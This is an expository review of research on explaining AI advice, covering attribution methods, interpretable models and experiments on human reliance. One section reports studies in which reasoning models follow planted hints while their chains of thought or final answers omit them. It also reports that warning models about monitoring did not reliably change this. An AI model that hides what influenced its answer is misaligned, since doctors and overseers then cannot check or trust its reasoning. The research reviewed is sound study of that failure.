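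AI can also select patients for another test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women with clear mammograms whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This comparison shows the value of MRI for the women the AI selected, but not whether the AI selected them better than a doctor would have.

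Sometimes users decide when the AI may act. In another part of the quiz tournament, AI teammates could answer without approval unless players muted them, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, but 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal. Under MASAI's rule, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each examination, so they did not have to make such judgements during a shift.

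### From paid volunteers to professionals

MASAI tested its division of work among women in a national screening programme. The experiments on adjusted probabilities, cognitive forcing, second opinions and evidence displays used participants recruited online, most of whom spent less than half an hour on simple tasks.

Professionals may respond differently from paid volunteers. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists who decided before seeing AI advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate. Deciding first could turn radiologists' over-reliance into under-reliance. Professionals also have less time to spare than volunteers. A 30-second wait before each result would add 50 minutes to a list of 100 scans, and a second opinion from a colleague would restore the double reading that AI reduced in the MASAI trial.

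Researchers have applied evidence displays to medical images, but mainly as demonstrations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) predicts that such displays will demand more effort than a recommendation, but argues that the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high and the decision-maker has time.

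Short experiments cannot show what happens once a design becomes routine. Quiz teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds, so practice may help people use AI advice. But after a few months, a doctor who has to record her own diagnosis before seeing each AI result might enter the first thing that comes to mind. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to record a diagnosis first or see the AI's advice immediately, and compare missed bleeds, false alarms and reading times over a year.

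## What does an explanation of AI advice tell its reader?

A doctor who asks why the CT tool reported a bleed may be asking any of four questions. How does the tool work in general? Which parts of this scan produced the result? What would have had to be different for the tool to report no bleed? What reasons are there to believe that this patient is bleeding?

Only the question about reasons concerns the patient. Correct answers to the others describe the software, which may be wrong. Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanation" in machine learning usually means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. The two are easy to confuse on a screen. For example, a highlighted region shows which part of the scan influenced the tool, but a doctor may take it for evidence of a bleed.

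### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow the whole calculation. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and a decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions. An additive model gives each feature a score and adds up the scores.

Rudin describes a list of three rules that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes to predict whether they will be re-arrested. A judge who reads it learns how the tool works, which facts led to this defendant's result and what would have changed it. She can also see what the rules ignore, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it. She still has to find out elsewhere whether the rules predict re-arrest well.

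### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

When a model is too complicated to read, developers can use a separate method to explain its predictions. One such method, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, while LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. The heat maps that some imaging tools display are also attributions, with pixels or regions as the inputs.

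A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. A bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved her loan if she earned £3,000 more. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses three uses for such explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a different one in future. Often many changes would have been enough (a smaller debt might also have got her the loan), so someone has to choose which to show.

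Other tools show similar past cases, but cases that software picks after making a prediction may not have influenced it. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that avoids this problem by calculating its predictions from weighted past cases, which users can inspect. But its most accurate settings spread the weight over the equivalent of 11–29% of the cases. With 1,000 past patients, a doctor would have 110 to 290 to look through, and relying on fewer makes the model less accurate.

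### Dividing one prediction between two features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The method divides the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction among the features.

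Suppose a tool estimates the risk that a patient has a chronic lung disease from two features: she uses an inhaler (A) and she is over 65 (B).

| What the tool knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The two features together raise the risk by 0.6. How much of this belongs to the inhaler depends on the order in which the tool learns the facts. If it learns A first, A raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5 and B then raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, so each adds 0.3. If it learns B first, B adds only 0.1 and A adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

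A = (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4

B = (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

The two values sum to 0.6, as they should, but they don't show that the features reinforce each other. A tool that predicted 0.6 from A alone and 0.4 from B alone would have the same attributions, even though each feature in that tool adds the same amount with or without the other.

The attributions also don't identify causes. Inhaler use predicts lung disease because doctors prescribe inhalers to people who already have trouble breathing, not because inhalers cause the disease. A counterfactual has the same weakness. The tool might well estimate a lower risk for the patient if she stopped using her inhaler, but stopping would not make her healthier.

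The attributions also don't show whether the prediction is right. If the patient has healthy lungs and uses the inhaler for occasional hay fever symptoms, the tool's estimate of 0.8 is badly misleading, but the attributions are still 0.4 and 0.2.

The attributions also depend on the comparison group. The starting value of 0.2 is the average prediction for some set of patients. In a lung clinic the average might be 0.6, and the same patient's attributions would then have to sum to 0.2.

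Real tools have more features, which makes the calculation much longer. Twenty features have over a million combinations of known and unknown, so software usually approximates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original general-purpose approximation assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear. The lung example would probably violate both assumptions, since older people are more likely to use inhalers, and age and inhaler use together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

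### Different methods, different answers

The inhaler's contribution to the prediction could reasonably be 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Adding this fact raises the prediction by 0.3 when the tool has no other information, and removing it lowers the prediction by 0.5 when the tool has all the other facts. The Shapley value is 0.4. All three numbers describe the tool correctly, but a doctor who sees only one is unlikely to know which comparison it is based on.

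Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial according to one method and against it according to another.

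Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. When the methods ranked words by their importance to a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 places. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels produced practically unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001.

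When researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that the person did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare users the choice, although two methods that agree can both be misleading.

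### What attributions cannot reveal

Some of these limits are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties that the methods' designers regard as strengths. A method is complete if the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, like the 0.6 above. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up the features' separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

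Suppose a tool predicts the risk of a bleed from a single feature, the dose of one drug. The average prediction is 0.2 and one patient's is 0.4, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 for the dose. The doctor wants to know whether a slightly lower dose would lower the predicted risk. It would if the predicted risk rises steadily with the dose, but not if it peaks at a lower dose and is already falling at the patient's. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, so the doctor cannot use it to answer her question.

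If the prediction for the patient were 0.2, the attribution would be zero, however steeply the risk changed around her dose. Bilodeau and colleagues found published research on clinical trials in which the researchers mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The general theorem concerns anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a particular case, for example that the risk rises with the dose or that it falls. Let specificity be the chance of a correct conclusion that she can count on when the risk rises, whatever the rest of the model is like, and sensitivity the same chance when it falls. Then

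specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. It does not apply to a linear model, whose attributions show the direction of each effect.

The theorem's worst cases might not arise in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They tested how well the attributions showed whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

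*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple models with correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of single ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct remedy of defining the question precisely and running the model many times. The doctor who wonders about the dose could enter several lower doses and see how the prediction changes, but she would not learn from this how the patient would respond.

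### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Many explanation methods approximate the original model with a simpler one. She points out that a perfect approximation would make the original unnecessary. If the approximation matches the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

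Even an approximation that makes the same predictions as a model can give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an approximation could reproduce many of a model's predictions with the rule that a person will be re-arrested because he is Black. That rule would misdescribe how the model made its predictions. Schmidt's recruiter received a similar explanation that was faithful to the model.

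Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps for an image classifier that was given a picture of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the classifier used, but not how it used them.

Her objection about approximation does not apply to every explanation. If the bank reruns its model with a higher income and the model approves the loan, the counterfactual explanation is true of the model, though incomplete because it describes only one change.

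Opaque models would still be worth their drawbacks if they were much more accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and readability, since complex models often achieve the best results on large datasets. Rudin calls it a "myth" that the two must conflict, particularly for tables of data with meaningful features. She reports that the three-rule list predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

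Readability can improve accuracy. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its source.

Recent evidence suggests that interpretable models are slightly less accurate in some cases. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable additive model had 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the opaque model would rank about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), an overview, describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks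 in which opaque models were somewhat more accurate, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. Rudin denies only that interpretability always reduces accuracy, so these results don't refute that claim.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* also reports that a predictor built from the explanations alone performed nearly as well as the opaque model, and concludes that users can keep the accuracy and lose little insight. But Rudin's re-arrest example shows why close predictions are not enough for a doctor, who also needs to know that the explanation names the features the model used.

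A later paper that Rudin co-wrote, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), repeats her proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Rudin and her colleagues expect this rule to allow opaque models rarely, if ever. How often it did would depend largely on what counts as "similarly" accurate. A hospital might give up 17 correct rankings in 1,000 for a model its doctors can check, or it might think the lost accuracy would harm too many patients.

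The rule would also take effort to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. Readable models are also harder to build for images than for tables, since three rules about age and past illnesses couldn't interpret a CT scan. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is difficult to define there, but she thinks developers can build in some readability without losing accuracy.

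### Explanations written by language models

A language model can answer all four questions fluently. Asked about a scan report, it might write that the patient probably has a bleed because the report describes a bright area after a fall. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe what produced the answer, even though it reads like a colleague's reasoning.

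Researchers have studied this question mostly through chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes two early findings. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers by adding biasing features to the prompts, and the models' explanations never mentioned those features. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalised their answers after the fact on realistic prompts with no planted bias.

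Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two of them on multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation includes what influenced the answer.

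Young repeated the test on 12 models released for anyone to run. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and did not consistently rise with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement, so the increase does not show that the model had improved. Classifying the same 10,276 cases in a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

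Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others: 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer. The professor figure is more relevant to medicine than the answer-key figure, because doctors are far more likely to mention a professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

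Readers may also never see the reasoning. When Young searched for keywords, he found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, though part of the difference could be because final answers are much shorter. Whatever the cause, a doctor who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

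### Tests with medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, they chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. This made Claude's answers easier to check but no more accurate, because it followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

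The researchers also asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then hid these passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This suggests that many steps were unnecessary, but it does not prove that the models made them up. A question may mention three signs of the same disease, and a model that used all three could reach the same answer from any two.

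*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. It measured faithfulness by whether the concepts in the explanation affected the answer. The same difficulty may affect this result, because easy questions tend to contain several clues that are each enough to answer them, so a correct answer may stay the same when any one is removed. The finding is still a reason not to judge an explanation by whether the answer is right.

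*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when someone runs the same prompt twice. Some of the switches in a hint experiment may therefore be due to chance rather than the hint, and researchers need repeated runs to find out how many.

### Evidence that these explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with hints detect only failures. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain that her age was decisive. An observer who reads this should be better at predicting the model's answer for an otherwise identical younger patient.

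They measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of the model's answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

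But 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The observers were AI models, and the cases were short descriptions with two possible answers, so a doctor might gain more or less from such explanations. The results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can describe the usual influence of age or blood pressure quite well and still omit a stray remark that changed the answer in one case.

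### Influences from outside the question

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with clues about the user's preferences, such as political views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material that a software tool had retrieved, such as emails or notes. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to record a decision to do so if the clue came from retrieved material, or if the model had to infer the preference from a clue that didn't state it. Both patterns held for all 15 models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove these differences.

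Suppose a language model reads a referral letter from a family doctor who suspects a bleed. The model advises that there is a bleed, partly because of the letter, but its explanation mentions only a bright patch on the scan. The radiologist looks at the patch and sees fresh blood. She now has a good reason for the diagnosis, although the explanation left out the letter's influence on the advice.

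The omission matters more if she cannot tell whether the patch is blood or calcium. She has read the letter too, so she may count the family doctor's suspicion twice. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of error among radiologists.

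## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Experimenters test whether explanations improve decisions by giving some people the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. If they compared explained advice with no advice, any improvement might come from the advice rather than the explanation.

Even the right comparison can mislead. Suppose people choose between two answers and the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. If they follow a share *f* of its correct advice and reject a share *r* of its wrong advice, then

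accuracy = *q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

An explanation might simply make people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. If agreement rises by *d* both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the proportion of cases the AI gets right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, a rise of ten percentage points in agreement raises accuracy by five points, although people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that is right half the time, the same rise leaves accuracy unchanged.

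### Highlighted words, examples and heat maps

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had seemed to help in many earlier experiments, but that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, participants judging whether reviews were fake or genuine were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

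Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

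Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with the most influential words also highlighted. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, highlighting the words behind its answer improved participants' accuracy by 5% over showing only its confidence. Most people who judged these reviews without help got them right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary of the AI.

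Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to solve the hard cases themselves. Still, for beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a person found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

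Other experiments had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people with no AI, people with its predictions, and people with both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered 44 studies from nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that AI assistance improved performance, but explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone. Nine papers is a small number, and results from the same paper may share its flaws.

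*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* tested 274 people and found no evidence that listing important features, showing similar examples, or doing both improved reliance on the AI's advice compared with giving no explanation. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

The results for clinicians are similar. Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2023 that explanations did not undo the harm a biased model did to clinicians' judgements of written cases. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Working alone, they were right in 82.5% of cases. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the increase from the heat map could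 easily be due to chance.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* looks more encouraging, but the experimenters showed participants only correct advice. In the formula above, *q* was 1, so anything that made people agree more often would have improved their accuracy.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which people may find easier to use than highlighted words. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 advised them and was right in 80% of the cases they saw. Written reasons led people to follow more of its advice, both right and wrong, and had no significant effect on their accuracy. When GPT-4's advice was wrong, the share of the trained tutors' answers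 that were also wrong rose from 66% without written reasons to 75% with them.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. Each student chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heat map from a specialised network or a few sentences from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

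Students were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their average confidence at these stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Students who had already settled on an answer after seeing the AI's may have been reluctant to change it again, so this design could underestimate the effect of explanations.

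Cohen and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment, where 100 students each saw only one kind of help. Students did better with any kind of AI help than alone, but those who saw written explanations, heat maps or probabilities did not do significantly better or worse than those who saw only the AI's answer. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while students who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 students in each group, even this difference could be due to chance.

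A more persuasive explanation does not necessarily make people rely on the AI more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's predictions, and others also saw an explanation it wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

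Accuracy did not differ significantly among neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations, or between any of these and the prediction alone. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations. The increase was uncertain with persuasive explanations and smaller still with extremely persuasive ones, which Marusich and colleagues suggest participants did not find convincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right about 70% of the time, an increase spread evenly over right and wrong advice should have raised accuracy.

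### A gain in accuracy without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made people more accurate. The experimenters asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 advised them based on each car's photographs and technical details, and its advice was right for 75% of the cars. The odds of a correct decision, meaning the number of correct decisions for each incorrect one, were about 16% higher with explanations.

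The improvement was small. The share of correct decisions rose from about 62.5% to 65.4%, while anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. The result passed the one-sided test that the experimenters had registered in advance, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.33.

By the formula, accuracy rose by 3.5 points (0.75 × 4.7) because people followed 4.7 percentage points more of the correct advice, and fell by 0.6 points (0.25 × 2.3) because they rejected 2.3 points less of the wrong advice. The net gain of 2.9 points is what one would expect if explanations had simply made people somewhat more willing to agree with the advice.

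Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions matched, seeing them led people to follow more of the correct advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its two conclusions matched. Participants seem to have treated the match as confirmation, although both conclusions came from the same model. When the conclusions conflicted, showing them made practically no difference.

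### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the reader verify the advice. Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a large maze. Finding a route could take a long time, but if the AI draws one, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A cited passage can work the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading one sentence. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive looks similar but is much less useful, because the review may praise the special effects at the start and call the film terrible at the end. The reader has to read the whole review to judge the answer.

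A list of feature weights gives the reader little help in checking a prediction. A judge could know exactly how much a defendant's age and past crimes added to his predicted risk of re-arrest and still not know whether he will be re-arrested. No explanation could settle that, because the outcome also depends on events that have not happened yet.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. If an AI guessed Einstein's birthplace and then found a passage that confirmed it, citing the passage as the source of the answer would be unfaithful, but a reader could still use it to check the answer. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but of no practical use to that reader.

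An explanation can reveal that an AI's advice rests on a bad reason, as when a lung cancer tool highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions. An AI is often wrong for a reason that sounds sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who then rejects its advice makes a mistake. A person who correctly dismisses the explanation still has to solve the case.

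To support their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to check the AI's answer. In the five tasks where the explanations did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people given explanations did not do better than both. In the remaining three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

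The match is less impressive than it looks, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. Some of the results are also open to dispute. Fok and Weld count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues had listed what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI did better alone.

### Is checking worth the effort?

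Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because checking it does not seem worth the effort, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking sufficiently easier.

A simplified version of this idea is that a person checks when

*e* × *b* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *b* is the benefit of catching an error and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose catching an error is worth 30 minutes of an insurance officer's time and the AI is wrong about one claim in ten. A check is then worth up to three minutes. If she needs ten minutes to read a claim, she will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that quotes the decisive sentence might reduce the check to one minute, and then she should make it. An explanation that takes nine minutes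 to assess would change nothing.

If the AI improved and got only one claim in 50 wrong, a check would be worth just 36 seconds, so she would skip even the one-minute check. As an AI becomes more accurate, people will use its explanations only if they can check them more quickly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

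Without highlighting, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium-sized mazes too. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to understand. A highlighted route, for example, is easier to follow than a written list of turns. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn more money for a correct answer.

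These results show that explanations can help people catch errors even when no rule forces them to think first. But each wrong route contained a mistake that anyone could see, and mistakes in explanations are rarely so obvious outside a laboratory.

### How well the two accounts fit the results

A highlighted route lets people check the answer in both small and large mazes, but it reduced over-reliance only in the largest. Being able to check the answer is therefore not enough, and the explanation also has to save enough work. Fok and Weld can accept this, since they also say that explanations help by reducing the work of verification.

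Time measurements by Chen and colleagues also support this. Tutors took an average of 6.7 seconds to judge a piece of praise without AI and 10.3 seconds when they had the AI's answer and its written reasons. Reading the reasons was more work than doing the task alone, so we would not expect fewer errors under either account. The visual puzzles may be another example, because readers have to translate a sentence about a pattern into a picture before they can check it against the shapes.

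A better account of the results for income, course grades and used cars is that people could not use the AI's explanations to check its advice. A description of a student's study habits can make a pass seem likely, but it cannot show that the student passed. The used-car experimenters make the same point about their own explanations, which described how the AI reached its advice but gave no additional evidence about the car.

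Neither account explains why people often agree more with an AI when it gives an explanation they cannot use. If they ignore the explanation because checking it takes too much effort, they should do about as well as people who never saw one. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention two suggestions from other researchers. An explanation may increase trust just by being there, or it may fix the AI's answer in a person's mind before she has thought of another. Either could have contributed to the tutors' increased over-reliance.

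The result of a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the hardest to fit with the others. In it, 80 students answered law school admission questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked ten difficult questions, six of which the model had answered correctly.

| What students saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
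| The answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations were better at accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, and they were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. Designers of explanations hope for this pattern, and students could not have produced it just by agreeing with the model more often. Each group had only 20 students, all with a background in science or engineering, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

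Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit for the same kind of question, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations in that experiment as impossible to check. The wording of the explanations may account for the difference. Bansal and colleagues used explanations of at most two sentences, and one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, so readers who saw a wrong answer also saw a competent case for it. ChatGPT-5 may have argued less convincingly when it was wrong, leaving flaws that students could find by rereading the question. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and note that the model, the task and the explanations all differed between their experiments.

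If the same task can be checkable with one explanation and uncheckable with another, researchers need to determine which it is before they see the results. They could show people answers with and without the explanation and measure how long people take to judge correctly whether each answer is right. An explanation that saves no time in this test should not reduce over-reliance in the main experiment, and if it did, that would be evidence against both accounts.

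The CT tool's highlighting would help more on some scans than on others. A small bleed may be hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points to it, so highlighting it could save the doctor a long search. If a bright patch might be either blood or calcium, highlighting it shows her where to look but doesn't help her decide which it is. When the tool reports no bleed, it has no region to highlight, so she can check that result only by reading the whole scan.

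## Are the people affected owed an explanation?

A doctor or loan officer wants an explanation of AI advice to decide well. The patient or loan applicant, who has to live with the decision, may want one for other reasons. Even if explanations did not make decisions more accurate, decision-makers might still owe an explanation to the people they decide about.

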